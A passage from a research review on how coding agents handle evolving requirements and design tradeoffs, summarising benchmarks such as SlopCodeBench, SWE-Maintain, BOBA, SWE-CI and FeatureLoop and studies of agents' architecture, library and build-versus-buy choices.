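
Benchmarks that grade a change immediately can't show whether its design will hold up when requirements change. Suppose two agents each write a worker to send a startup's welcome email. One worker can send any message at any time, while the other has the text, recipient and timing fixed in the code. Both pass the initial tests. The difference appears only when the company asks for a reminder after three days, then a French translation, then a text message for people who ignore their email.

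To find that difference, an experimenter has to give the agent one request at a time, without revealing later ones, and have it build on its own earlier code. If the experimenter replaces that code with a reference solution between requests, the agent never has to deal with the results of its own choices.

### A search tool that keeps growing

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is a test of this kind, released in March and later revised. It has 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints, with three to eight per problem. The agent starts with an empty folder. Each checkpoint starts a new session, in which the agent gets a new request and its own earlier code but no record of its earlier reasoning. The request describes only what the program must do when somebody runs it or calls it over a network, and leaves the files, functions and internal structure to the agent. The agent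 never sees the tests that check its code.

One of the problems asks for a command-line tool that searches source code. Its five checkpoints are:

1. Search Python files for exact text or for regular expressions, which are patterns of characters.
2. Search JavaScript and C++ files as well.
3. Search by the structure of the code, using rules with placeholders such as $X that stand for any single piece of code.
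4. Select code with further kinds of rule, and automatically fix what the rules find.
5. Support Go, Rust and Java.

An agent that scatters Python-specific details throughout its first version has to rewrite much of it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth. An agent that builds everything around regular expressions runs into problems at the third checkpoint, because regular expressions handle nested code badly. The tool then needs a parser for each language to work out how the code is structured.

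An experienced engineer might have anticipated some of this. In the first request, the tool searches only Python, but each rule can include a list of languages, in which "python" is the only permitted entry. People rarely specify a list for a single value unless they expect to add more. The engineer could prepare for other languages immediately, or follow YAGNI ("you aren't gonna need it") and restructure the code when the second request arrives.

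Agents often did neither, and tended instead to add new branches to functions that were already complicated. In one solution to the search problem, a single function had grown to 117 lines by the last checkpoint, with a branch for each kind of rule. On another problem, a tool for managing computing resources, the main function Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. It first used a standard library to read the user's options. By the end, the agent had replaced the library with a hand-written loop that repeated the same two branches for each of seven options, although one shared helper function could have handled them all.

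### Putting a number on decay

Orlanski and colleagues call this pattern structural erosion and measure it with cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function. It is roughly one more than the number of places where the function branches. They give each function a mass and then work out how much of the total sits in the complicated ones:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

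erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

The square root gives complexity more weight than length. In a hypothetical example with invented figures, the search tool has three functions, and the agent supports JavaScript and C++ by adding three branches and 11 lines to the function that finds matches.

| Function | Mass at checkpoint 1 | Mass at checkpoint 2 |
|---|---|---|
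| Read the rules | 4 × √16 = 16 | 4 × √16 = 16 |
| Find matches | 9 × √25 = 45 | 12 × √36 = 72 |
| Print the results | 3 × √16 = 12 | 3 × √16 = 12 |
| Total | 73 | 100 |
| Erosion | 0 | 72 / 100 = 0.72 |

If the agent had put the three branches in a new function, no function would have passed the threshold and erosion would have stayed at zero. A weakness of the measure is that just three branches can change this program's score from perfect to bad. The score changes much less abruptly in a program with hundreds of functions.

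Erosion rose in 77 per cent of the agents' runs, and the average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Some growth is natural in a program that does more at each step, so Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 Python projects on GitHub, from hobby projects to major frameworks, at up to 30 points in each project's history. The agents' programs had an average erosion of 0.68, twice the human projects' 0.34. Erosion rose in 53 per cent of the human projects they compared over time. It rose about five times as fast per step in the agents' code as in the human projects, but this comparison is loose because a step between two sampled points in a human project's history may cover one small edit or months of work.

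A human project of the same age and purpose would be a better comparison than a framework that has had years of cleaning up. It is also unclear how much harm a given level of erosion does. Projects with over 10,000 GitHub stars had an average erosion score of 0.37, slightly higher than the 0.33 for hobby projects with under 100 stars. SciPy, a scientific library that researchers worldwide depend on, scores 0.44.

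In the problems Orlanski and colleagues tested, agents working on heavily eroded programs were hardly more likely to fail the next request than agents working on tidy ones. Erosion had a correlation of −0.02 with the pass rate at the next checkpoint and 0.17 with the cost of that checkpoint. The number of lines of code predicted both better, with correlations of −0.21 and 0.50. Eroded code may still be unpleasant for people to read.

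### What a score of 16 per cent contains

None of the 15 models that Orlanski and colleagues tested solved any problem from start to finish. The best, GPT-5.5, passed 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8 per cent) under strict scoring. In November 2026, GPT-6 Astra was at 32 checkpoints (16.3 per cent) on the *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard of Snorkel AI, which also helped to fund the benchmark. The three extra checkpoints could easily be luck, so these results show little sign of the rapid progress that agents made on maintainers' rubrics over the same months.

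These figures are very low, but strict scoring carries early errors forward. A checkpoint counts only if the program passes every test for that checkpoint and all earlier ones. Suppose an agent has an 80 per cent chance of getting each of five checkpoints right and never repairs a mistake. Even if its design is excellent throughout, its chance of a strict pass falls from 80 per cent at the first checkpoint to 33 per cent at the fifth, and its average score is 54 per cent.

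The leaderboard also reports the share of checkpoints that pass all their new tests and the share that pass the core tests, which cover behaviour stated or shown in the request. We can use these shares to work out which kinds of tests GPT-6 Astra failed.

| Result | Checkpoints | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every test, old and new | 32 | 16% |
| Passed every new test but failed an old one | 30 | 15% |
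| Passed the core tests but failed other new tests | 74 | 38% |
| Failed a core test | 60 | 31% |

In the largest group of checkpoints, the agent built the main feature but missed something less obvious, such as how the program should respond to a faulty input file. Either a tangled design or a careless reading of the requirements can cause such failures. Only the 30 checkpoints in the second row failed purely because of earlier requirements, and some of those may have carried over an earlier bug unrelated to the program's structure.

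Across the models in the original study, the share of checkpoints that passed the core tests fell from 64.6 per cent at the start of the problems to 35.5 per cent at the end. Early designs may have made later work harder, but the later requests may also have been more difficult in themselves. Searching code by structure, for example, is clearly harder than searching for text. SlopCodeBench can't separate the two explanations because no agent attempts the later requests on a well-designed version of the same program.

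### Asking for cleaner code

The standard instructions in SlopCodeBench tell the agent to implement a program that fully solves the specification, and add, "That is all you need to do." The agent has no reason to expect further requests. A human contractor given the same instructions might also write a quick solution, so the main results are evidence about what agents do by default rather than the best they can do.

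Orlanski and colleagues also tried two other sets of instructions with three OpenAI models. One, which they call anti-slop, listed habits to avoid, including oversized functions, heavy nesting and long if-else chains. The other told the agent to plan, write a simple solution, check it and then refactor.

| Model | Instructions | Erosion | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Standard | 0.64 | 11.2% |
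| | Anti-slop | 0.42 | 11.2% |
| | Plan first | 0.55 | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Standard | 0.51 | 10.7% |
| | Anti-slop | 0.28 | 9.2% |
| | Plan first | 0.39 | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.49 | 14.8% |
| | Anti-slop | 0.21 | 9.2% |
| | Plan first | 0.29 | 8.2% |

With the anti-slop instructions, two of the three models wrote code that was less eroded than the average human project. So agents can write simpler functions when asked, and part of the gap between agents and people comes from the instructions. But the programs mostly kept getting worse from their better starting point. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop instructions finished with cleaner code than it started with. Both sets of instructions also raised the cost of a checkpoint by 12 per cent on average.

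The cleaner programs didn't pass more tests. GPT-5.5's strict score fell from 29 checkpoints to 18 with the anti-slop instructions. The drop may be partly chance, or the instructions may have caused it directly, because they warned against unusual defensive checks and many of the hidden tests cover error handling. But if erosion were the main reason later checkpoints failed, halving it should have helped.

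Newer models behave similarly when they spend more effort on reasoning. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5's erosion fell from 0.70 at medium effort to 0.50 at a very high setting, which cost four times as much. Its strict score also fell, from 14.3 per cent to 12.8 per cent.

### The same task from two starting points

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents do worse on later changes when they build on their own code instead of the developers' code. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, uses 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. An agent made the first change, then attempted the second and third twice, once on top of its own work and once on top of the developers' original changes. Five coding systems, each running on two models, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

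Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code than when they started from the developers' code. The gap grew to 14 points when Pan and colleagues also required the tests for earlier changes to pass. They then split the cases by whether the agent's starting code already failed any of those earlier tests. The success rates below count a task as solved only if all the tests pass, old and new.

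| Agent's starting code | Pairs | Success on developers' code | Success on agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Already failed earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passed all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

When the agent's earlier work was correct, it did as well on its own code as on the developers'. Nearly all the drop in performance came from earlier mistakes, which agents almost never repaired. Part of the large gap in the second row is automatic, since an agent can't succeed without fixing the old failure. But agents whose earlier work contained mistakes were also 7.6 percentage points less likely to complete the new task itself.

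In one case, an agent repeated its own mistake in the next task. The project, unidiff, reads lists of changes to files. Its developers made it accept ordinary text by wrapping the text so that the program could read it like a file. The agent instead split the text into lines, which removed the line endings, and its code failed the hidden tests. The next task was to let another part of the program accept text. The agent copied whichever approach was already in the code, so it passed when it started from the developers' version and failed again when it started from its own.

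Pan and colleagues conclude that the technical debt agents leave for later agents consists mainly of failing tests rather than code that is harder to maintain. This is convincing for the changes they studied, but those changes were small. The developers' versions typically altered 17 lines in one file, which leaves as little room for large design decisions as the tasks in METR's study did, and half of the projects had fewer than 1,750 lines of Python. Three steps also give a poor structure little time to cause problems. The models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, were not the strongest available, and no system solved more than 53 per cent of the first tasks.

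The results are also consistent with a small disadvantage. After removing tasks that the agent's earlier changes had already solved, Pan and colleagues could rule out a loss of more than half a point on the measure that includes the earlier tests, but on the new task alone the loss could be as large as 3.8 points.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) reached a similar result with stronger models and longer sequences. It tested ten models on 280 chains of 20 requests each, drawn from the histories of 140 projects. On average, the models finished 51 per cent of chains with every test passing. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 67 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra reached 53 per cent. When all the earlier work in a chain was correct, every model compared was within four percentage points of its success rate on human-written code. When the earlier work contained a mistake, the next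 request failed about twice as often.

Small error rates can explain much of this. An agent that fails 4.6 per cent of requests would complete 20 in a row without a mistake only 39 per cent of the time, which matches the average share of chains that Cuadron and Gupta report as having no failure along the way. The agents seldom noticed their errors. When asked whether finished work was correct, they were right 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Telling them once that verification had failed and allowing one attempt at a repair raised the share of completed chains from 51 to 59 per cent, although the repairs also broke some tests that had been passing.

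These chains leave the agent less freedom than SlopCodeBench does. A model wrote the requests, which average about 600 words, from the developers' own tests. Requests this detailed probably settle many design questions in advance.

### Months of history and repeated corrections

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer stretch of development. Each of its 100 tasks starts with a real project as it stood on one date and aims for its state an average of 233 days and 71 changes later. One agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, a second agent changes the code, and the two repeat this for up to 20 rounds.

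Chen and colleagues score each round by how much of the gap to the later version the agents have closed, from 0 for no progress to 1 for all of it, with negative scores if they have broken more than they have fixed. They then take an average that can give later rounds more weight:

EvoScore = Σ γⁱaᵢ / Σ γⁱ

Here aᵢ is the score in round i, and γ is at least 1. Suppose one agent scores 0.6 in each of three rounds, while another scores 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Both average 0.6 with γ = 1, but with γ = 2 the improving agent gets 0.73 while the steady one still gets 0.6. A γ above 1 gives later rounds more weight, on the idea that a maintainable design lets an agent keep making progress. An agent that keeps repairing a messy program could also score well, so EvoScore measures persistence as well as design.

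Most of the 20 models broke at least one test that had been passing in more than three-quarters of the tasks. Only two models, both Claude Opus, avoided this in more than half of the tasks. These rates probably exaggerate the problem, because the instructions forbade both agents from running any tests, which competent engineers and coding agents normally do.

The same caution applies to another of the study's results. On tasks that the agents solved, all 20 models did worse than the human developers on the maintainability index, which combines several measures such as complexity. The agents also changed fewer lines than the developers had. Chen and colleagues suggest that the developers' extra lines were meant to improve the code's structure. That may be right, but the programming agent may also have changed fewer lines because its instructions were to make only necessary changes.

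*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a user keeps adding requests and reporting faults. Its benchmark, FeatureLoop, has 61 tasks in 34 existing projects. In one task, the user of a drawing program asks for a menu that creates connected shapes, and later asks for the connecting lines to follow when somebody drags a shape. If a line stays behind, the user reports it. The agent gets at most two attempts to correct each stage.

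GPT-6 Astra completed 44 tasks (72.1 per cent), one more than each of four other models. That is far better than any strict score on SlopCodeBench, but here the agents start with a working project and are told about their failures. Even with these reports, only 15.4 per cent of the stages that failed at first were fully correct after two corrections, across the 12 models. When Feng and colleagues later rechecked requirements that had been working, they found that agents had broken 11.4 per cent of them.

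In another version of the experiment, the agents received every requirement at the beginning. They completed 40.3 per cent of tasks this way, compared with 51.6 per cent when the requests came one at a time without any fault reports. Handling everything in one session may have been too much work at once. Still, engineers usually find it easier to choose a suitable design when they know what is coming, so the full list should have helped the agents more if poor foresight were their main weakness.

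### Poor designs or plain mistakes

Most of the failures in these studies look like ordinary mistakes that agents don't notice and then build on. More careful testing would prevent many of them without any improvement in design. The usual measures of untidy code also predict poorly whether later agents will have trouble. Pan and colleagues tested six properties of an agent's earlier change, including its size and complexity, and none predicted when correct code would hinder the next task.

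Correct code can still be harder to change. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* removed working functions from real projects and had agents write them again. Once the new and original versions had passed the same tests, it compared how well agents could make a further change to each. Agents usually did worse on the agent-written version. The average loss was 4 points for bug fixes and 8 for refactoring, and the largest loss for any model on one set of tasks was 13 points. The models date from 2025 and early 2026, and the newer ones in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment lost less.

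Complexity didn't explain those losses either. The clearest sign of trouble was that the agent's code checked inputs or handled errors differently from the human's. For example, the human version of a function might stop with an error when a value was missing, while the agent's version continued with an empty one. The tests didn't cover missing values, but the next change relied on the human version's behaviour. Which part of the program should handle bad data is a small design decision, and the agent probably made it unintentionally.

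Pan and colleagues describe a similar case. A developer updating a scheduling library for Python 3 defined two missing names once for the whole file, while the agent fixed only the lines that the current task used. Both versions passed the tests for two tasks. Later code relied on the shared names, and the agent's version then failed 8 of 10 tests. The comparison is a little unfair, because the developers wrote that later code knowing that the names existed, but the agent had still left the underlying problem unfixed.

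FeatureLoop has the best evidence of larger design faults. On tasks that no model completed, 32.4 per cent of failures arose because different parts of the program held conflicting versions of the same information, compared with 2.6 per cent on tasks that some models completed. In the startup's email system, this could happen if the signup page and the worker each kept a separate unsubscribe list. An agent could correct either list and pass a test of that part, and the company would still email people who had asked it to stop. The remedy is to change the system's structure so that both parts use one list.

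Existing projects may also protect agents from such faults. In SWE-Maintain and in Cuadron and Gupta's chains, people had chosen the architecture before the agent started work. But agents seem to struggle to work within an imposed structure. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents' test pass rate was 27 points lower when the task added structural constraints, such as required layers. It also cites Larsen and Moghaddam, who found no change in the number of architectural smells, or signs of poor large-scale structure, after Java projects adopted agents, though people were presumably still reviewing the work in those projects.

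In SlopCodeBench, the agent chooses the architecture, but the benchmark has no human version for comparison. A better experiment would combine the two methods by having engineers build the first two stages of the search tool, then having agents attempt the third on both the engineers' version and their own. If both versions were correct and the agents still did better on the engineers', the difference would come from the design. None of these studies ran this experiment. They also used agents for all the later work, so they don't show whether people would find the code harder to change, which researchers have tested separately.

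A sequence of requests can also favour building early. The product in SlopCodeBench always grows, so the benchmark has the same bias as training tasks that always end in growth. Real requests are less predictable. Feng and colleagues judged that 85 of the 147 later groups of requirements in FeatureLoop depended on information that the agent couldn't have had earlier, while 42 continued in a direction that earlier requests supported. They thought only 16 cases were clear enough and safe enough to build ahead.

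## Do agents choose differently when the team, budget or risk changes?

The most direct test of an agent's judgement is to change one circumstance, such as the team, budget or risk, while keeping the request, code and tests the same, and see whether the agent's choice changes when experts' choices do. The experiments on changing requirements instead altered the request and kept the circumstances fixed.

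Suppose an agent has to add an appointments page to a small web application, and the request doesn't say how to protect the data. The agent could use a single database and copy it to another machine every night. Or it could add a standby database that takes over within seconds if the first one fails, but this takes more work to set up and maintain. In one version of the task, the page is for a tennis club, whose members can ring the secretary if it goes down. In the other, a dialysis unit will use it to schedule patients. Most engineers would choose the nightly copy for the club and the standby database for the dialysis unit, and an agent passes only if it makes both choices.

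The same task can also test changes in budget and team. The experimenter could keep the dialysis unit but cut its budget until it can't afford a second machine. Another version could replace its operations team with one part-time developer, who might do better to rent a database that a hosting company maintains.

A good test also includes changes that shouldn't affect the choice. Replacing tennis with squash is an easy example. A hospital canteen that posts its weekly menu is harder, because "hospital" sounds serious but a missing menu harms nobody. An agent that had only learned to associate medical words with extra hardware would choose correctly for the dialysis unit, but it would also add hardware the canteen doesn't need.

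### Scoring pairs instead of single cases

The share of correct answers is a misleading score for this test. For example, a test might have 40 pairs of cases, with the simpler design right for one case in each pair and the more elaborate design right for the other. A model that always picks the simpler design would get 40 of the 80 cases right but would never get both cases in a pair right.

| Hypothetical model | Cases right | Complete pairs right |
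|---|---|---|
| Always picks the simpler design | 40 of 80 | 0 of 40 |
| Tosses a coin | about 40 of 80 | about 10 of 40 |
| Picks the simpler design but recognises half of the exceptions | 60 of 80 | 20 of 40 |
| Makes a random mistake in one case out of ten | about 72 of 80 | about 32 of 40 |

The two scores are related by a simple formula:

complete pairs = cases right − 40 + pairs with both cases wrong

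The first two models have the same accuracy, but the coin gets both halves right in more pairs. It sometimes gets both halves of a pair wrong, so more of its correct answers fall together in other pairs. A model with 75 per cent accuracy could get both halves right in anywhere from 20 to 30 pairs.

Human engineers wouldn't get every pair right either, so the experimenter should give them the same cases and measure how often they change their choice. Models also vary from one run to the next, so each case needs several attempts. A finer version of the test would raise the stakes in steps to find where the model's choice changes, because a model can switch in the right direction but only at stakes far higher than those that justify the switch.

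No published study seems to have tested whether agents choose differently when the team, budget or risk changes, though we may have missed a recent one. The closest experiments either vary something else about the project or test single decisions without a second version to compare.

### Existing code and written rules

*Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the ideal design. The researchers built a small task-management program and asked four agents to add the same feature to different versions of it. The study's 5,625 trials also covered some open-source projects. For each of six design choices, the hidden tests accepted either of two solutions. For example, the new feature could return a task's identifier as the number 1 or as the text "1".

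Four agents using fairly recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Sol, all preferred the same solution for each choice when there was no relevant code to copy. When the existing code consistently did the opposite, they followed it in 359 of 360 trials. So agents do give up their defaults when the project gives them a reason to.

The nearest code had the most influence on the agents. They adopted the less popular solution 96 per cent of the time when three files about tasks used it, but 4 per cent of the time when three files about projects used it instead. In one setup, moving one example from one file to another raised the adoption rate from 0 to 100 per cent.

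Most maintainers would approve of an agent that follows local conventions, as the instructions in this part of the experiment required. But an example's location in the code is a poor guide to whether the design is right. An engineer who found two styles in the same program would probably want to know which was newer, or why they differed.

Zhu and colleagues also tried to get the agents to depart from the existing code. With no guidance, the agents never did. A code example with no explanation worked in 38 of 60 trials, and a written rule worked in 59. In four open-source projects, adding a rule to the agent's file of standing instructions raised successes from 0 to 117 out of 120.

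These rules named the solution and said that it took priority, so the agents didn't have to work it out themselves. An equivalent rule for the dialysis unit would tell the agent to set up a standby database. A team that has already made a decision can therefore get agents to follow it nearly every time. This doesn't show whether an agent would reach the same decision after reading about the patients, and the choice between a number and a piece of text doesn't depend on budget or risk.

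### Python by default

Older models often chose familiar technology even when they seemed able to identify a better option. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to write the initial code for five kinds of project. Python is usually too slow for these projects or gives too little control over memory. One example was a trading platform that must react very quickly. The researchers collected 100 responses from each model for each project.

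Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model ever used Rust, which is designed for this kind of work. Twist and colleagues also asked the models to rank the best languages for each project. The models seldom ranked Python highly, and the language they ranked first was also the one they used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations.

A paired test has to examine what the agent builds. A model asked only which design suits the tennis club and which suits the dialysis unit might answer both correctly and then build the same thing for each. An engineering manager who judges an agent by asking its opinion on architecture could be misled in the same way.

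However, the request for "initial code" did not specify who would maintain the program or how long it would last, and many good teams would write a first prototype in Python. The models also differed. For the trading platform, Claude 3.5 Haiku used Python every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet used Java or C++ in 93 per cent of its responses. All eight models are now old, and they answered single prompts rather than working as agents.

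Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on current models. Twist and colleagues cite early evidence from 2026 that agents working in established projects use a wider range of libraries and are disciplined about adding new ones. That fits the finding that existing code influences an agent's choices more than its defaults do. The defaults probably matter most in new projects, where there is no code to follow and the early choices are the hardest to reverse.

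### Building instead of buying

Another tradeoff is whether to write a component or use somebody else's. A ready-made service may save months of work, but it costs money and makes the company depend on a supplier. Amplifying, a research firm whose customers sell tools to developers, has measured how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, makes this choice.

In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Claude Code 100 short requests, such as "add user authentication", in up to four starter projects. None of the requests named a tool. Across three models and three runs each, they could identify a main choice in 2,073 of 2,430 responses. In 136 of the others, the agent asked a question first. In 252 of the 2,073 (12 per cent), the agent wrote its own code instead of using an existing tool.

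Newer models gave different answers to the same requests. According to Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, published in July 2026, Claude Fable 5 wrote its own code in 21.4 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 20.5 per cent. The change was largest for caching, or keeping copies of data that a program needs often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own cache, while Fable 5 did so 57 per cent of the time. The firm's headlines are a poor guide to the trend, because in February it announced that agents "build, not buy", and in July it described the same February models as ones that buy.

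In 13 of 20 categories, the tool Fable 5 chose most often changed with the project's existing technology. To send email from a web application built with Next.js, it chose the service Resend in 86 per cent of its answers, because such applications often run on platforms that can't keep a connection to a mail server open. For a Python program that could send its own mail, it wrote the code itself in 60 per cent of its answers. Each percentage is based on about 15 answers, but the pattern is sensible.

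Fable 5 also gave good reasons for its caches. In one project, it explained that a cache in the program's own memory was "the right fit for a single-process deployment" and kept the interface small so that the team could switch to Redis, a separate caching service, if they later ran several copies of the program. All 16 caches it wrote came with a note naming Redis as the replacement. An experienced engineer applying yagni would do much the same.

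Other choices reflected the agent's limitations more than the company's needs. When asked to add sign-in to one project, Fable 5 wrote its own code because the service Supabase "needs an account and API keys only you can create". A person can create the account in a few minutes, while a mistake in custom sign-in code can expose every user. Fable 5 wrote its own authentication in 64 per cent of cases, slightly more often than it wrote its own cache, although a faulty cache usually does much less harm. Amplifying calls custom code "fine for a cache and worth a second look for auth". However, the starter projects had no users to protect, so a simple sign-in page may be a reasonable placeholder.

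None of the requests described the team, its budget or the consequences of a failure, so we don't know whether Fable 5 would write its own sign-in code for the tennis club but buy a service for the dialysis unit. Amplifying could test this by running its 100 requests again with one sentence added about the company.

Amplifying compared Claude with the Chinese models Kimi and GLM, and reports that the same questions led to different choices in English and in Chinese. Language looks irrelevant to these choices, but some difference might be justified because a team in China may not have access to the same services. An agent that guesses the team's location from the language of the question should say so.

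### How models compare with software architects

Lack of textbook knowledge is probably not the main obstacle. Santilli, Daghero and Moghaddam (2026), in *SAKE*, wrote 2,154 multiple-choice questions on software architecture and gave them to 11 models, which scored high overall. The models did worse on questions about which design would achieve a desired quality, such as availability. Longer prompts tended to lower their accuracy on these questions, while helping with simple recall. This could affect paired tests, because describing the team, budget and risk makes the prompt longer. Santilli and colleagues acknowledge, though, that a question with one correct answer doesn't measure judgement about a real system.

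Models can also list many considerations. *Supporting architecture evaluation for ATAM scenarios with LLMs* (2025) compared Microsoft Copilot with students using the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method. Copilot listed more risks, sensitivity points and tradeoffs. But students are not experienced architects, and the study left a deeper analysis of the tradeoffs' accuracy to later work. A long list can make a decision harder if most of the items don't matter to the company.

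Comparisons with experts are less favourable. *Assistants, Not Architects* (Sahu, Bothra and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemini 3 Pro's descriptions of 11 software systems with a human expert's. Companies use these systems to run large applications, and the descriptions included what each system requires and what it can't work with.

| Gemini 3 Pro's answers | Properties |
|---|---|
| Agreed with the expert | 11 |
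| Wrong | 20 |
| Correct but absent from the expert's list | 14 |
| On the expert's list but missed by the model | 22 |

Of the 45 properties that the model listed, 20 were wrong. For instance, it claimed that Linkerd, which manages traffic between services, can't work with Docker, which packages programs to run anywhere. The claim came from an obscure conflict between two particular versions. An architect who believed it would reject a good design, however carefully they weighed everything else. The model's answers were almost perfect on computer hardware, where manufacturers publish clear specifications.

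Sahu and colleagues also report that models' designs stick to familiar patterns. They have an interest in showing that models need help, because their system, Kepler, uses a mathematical solver to find a design that satisfies facts that experts have recorded. Gemini 3 Pro was working from documents, whereas a coding agent could have installed both programs and discovered that they worked together.

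The most direct comparison of written decisions is rather old. *Using LLMs in Software Design* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Dhar and colleagues gave models the context of architectural decisions and asked them to write the decisions. The models' answers were relevant but fell short of human performance. The experiment gave only one context for each decision, so it can't show whether a different context would have changed the answer.

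Wang and colleagues studied how people use models for design by examining 291 ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared on GitHub between May 2023 and January 2025, and by surveying 65 practitioners. Developers mainly asked for information or for code that implemented a design, and most tasks concerned details rather than the overall architecture. Practitioners valued the models for replacing search engines and finding design flaws early, but they reported six limitations, including that the output depended on project context.

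People often don't tell a model about their team, budget or risk. *The Role of LLMs in Collaborative Software Design* (2026) observed people designing software in pairs, and only four pairs told the model about constraints and decisions from outside the conversation. Three pairs asked it to make a decision for them, and a pair put one of its recommendations, the phone-app framework React Native, straight into their design.

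Models also have some trouble with context when they judge other people's work. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026) asked models whether software violated its project's recorded decisions. Of the 92 wrong verdicts it analysed, 26 came from models failing to infer context that was implicit or missing. The largest group, 39, involved decisions about infrastructure and deployment, the category that a standby database falls under.

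### When an agent writes up the decision

A well-written explanation doesn't show that the reasons an agent gives determined its choice. *A-SAW* (Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider, 2026) describes a workflow at a large industrial company in which an agent drafts architecture documents and a person must approve each one. The agent works from diagrams, templates and notes in a shared repository. For every design decision, the template requires at least one alternative and the reason for rejecting it.

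Klatt and colleagues scored 45 documents against a rubric. Documents that people wrote before the company adopted the new tools averaged 58 per cent, while the agent's averaged 89 per cent. The agent's scores also varied less, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points instead of 19.2. Part of the improvement came from the templates and better source material.

However, the agent was mostly recording choices people had already made, because each of its 13 documents was a new version of one a person had written. The rubric also measured whether a document was complete, consistent and traceable to its requirements, not whether the design was sound. A document that recommended a standby database for the hospital canteen could score very well if it named an alternative and gave a reason for rejecting it.

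Klatt and colleagues interviewed 13 of the company's practitioners, and 11 rejected agent output that no person had reviewed. One warned that reviewers might check less carefully because the documents looked so polished.

### Choosing among engineers' proposals

An older benchmark, OpenAI's SWE-Lancer (2025), included "manager" tasks based on real issues in open-source projects. Several engineers had proposed ways to fix each issue, and the model had to pick the proposal that the project had chosen.

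*SWE-Manager* (Tan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 picked the correct proposal 44 per cent of the time. Issues in the paper's own collection had 2.6 proposals on average. If the benchmark's issues are similar, a random pick would be right at least 38 per cent of the time, so GPT-5 wasn't much better than chance. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and there seem to be no published scores for newer models.

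Tan and colleagues also trained a small model, with 8 billion parameters, to make these choices from maintainers' past decisions. It was right 53 per cent of the time, more often than GPT-5, which supports the view that models can learn design judgement from examples. But in a separate test, where agents wrote both the proposals and the code, they resolved 55.6 per cent of issues whether the small model or GPT-5 chose and refined the plan.

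The most useful part of the study is its analysis of why maintainers had preferred one proposal to another in 339 cases.

| Main reason for the choice | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Lower risk, such as a small change that is easy to check | 42.8% |
| A deeper fix, such as one that removes the root cause | 29.2% |
| Easier maintenance | 16.2% |
| Other reasons, including product expectations and speed of delivery | 11.8% |

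The first two reasons often conflict. Maintainers might prefer a small fix when the main danger is breaking something else, and a deeper one when a narrow patch would leave the system fragile. Engineers therefore switch between designs as circumstances change, and a paired test checks whether an agent does the same.

The manager tasks can't show whether a model changes its choice when the circumstances change, because each issue appears in only one version. A model that always chose the smallest and safest change would presumably do fairly well, just as a model that always picks the simpler design gets half of the 80 cases right. To turn the tasks into a paired test, somebody would have to write a second version of each issue in which a different proposal is best, then ask maintainers whether they agree.

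### Tight budgets

Some experiments have tested how agents handle budgets, but the budget usually limits the agent's own work. In *BAGEN* (2026), Lin, Wang and colleagues stopped five models at each step of a task and asked how much more of the budget they would need. The models could give a range or declare the task impossible. The tasks included fixing software, solving puzzles, searching for information and managing a simulated warehouse.

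In all four kinds of task, all five models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. Claude Opus 4.7 fixed the most software issues, at 72 per cent, but the true cost fell within its predicted range only 30 per cent of the time. On attempts that eventually failed, the models still usually predicted success after using 60 per cent of the budget.

An agent that underestimates the resources its own work will take might also underestimate the work of running a standby database, and so recommend elaborate designs too readily. This is plausible, but Lin and colleagues didn't test it. Most of their budgets limited tokens or steps. The warehouse task is closer to a business decision because it limited money, time and storage space, but even there they scored the agent's forecasts, not the quality of its purchases.

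Models given the same budget can also spend it differently. In *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran programming contests in which agents spent credits on reasoning, hints and tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted many problems and accepted more failures, while GPT-5-Codex attempted only those it was confident of solving. The two best agents generally scored around 15 of the 54 points available, but GPT-5-Codex reached 29 in one run. Zhou and colleagues conclude that excessive caution held GPT-5-Codex back more than lack of ability did.

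A company's choice of model may therefore partly determine how cautious its designs are. But both models date from 2025, and a contest with fixed rules and a visible score leaves out most of what makes a project budget hard to manage. The main comparison also gave every agent the same credit limit, so it provides little evidence of whether a model would change its strategy under a different limit.

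### Higher stakes

*Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varied the stakes in poker. Six models played Texas Hold'em, first against copies of themselves and then against each other. Every player started with 1,000 chips. The big blind, a compulsory bet that sets the minimum bet for joining a hand, rose from 10 chips to 50, 100 and finally 200.

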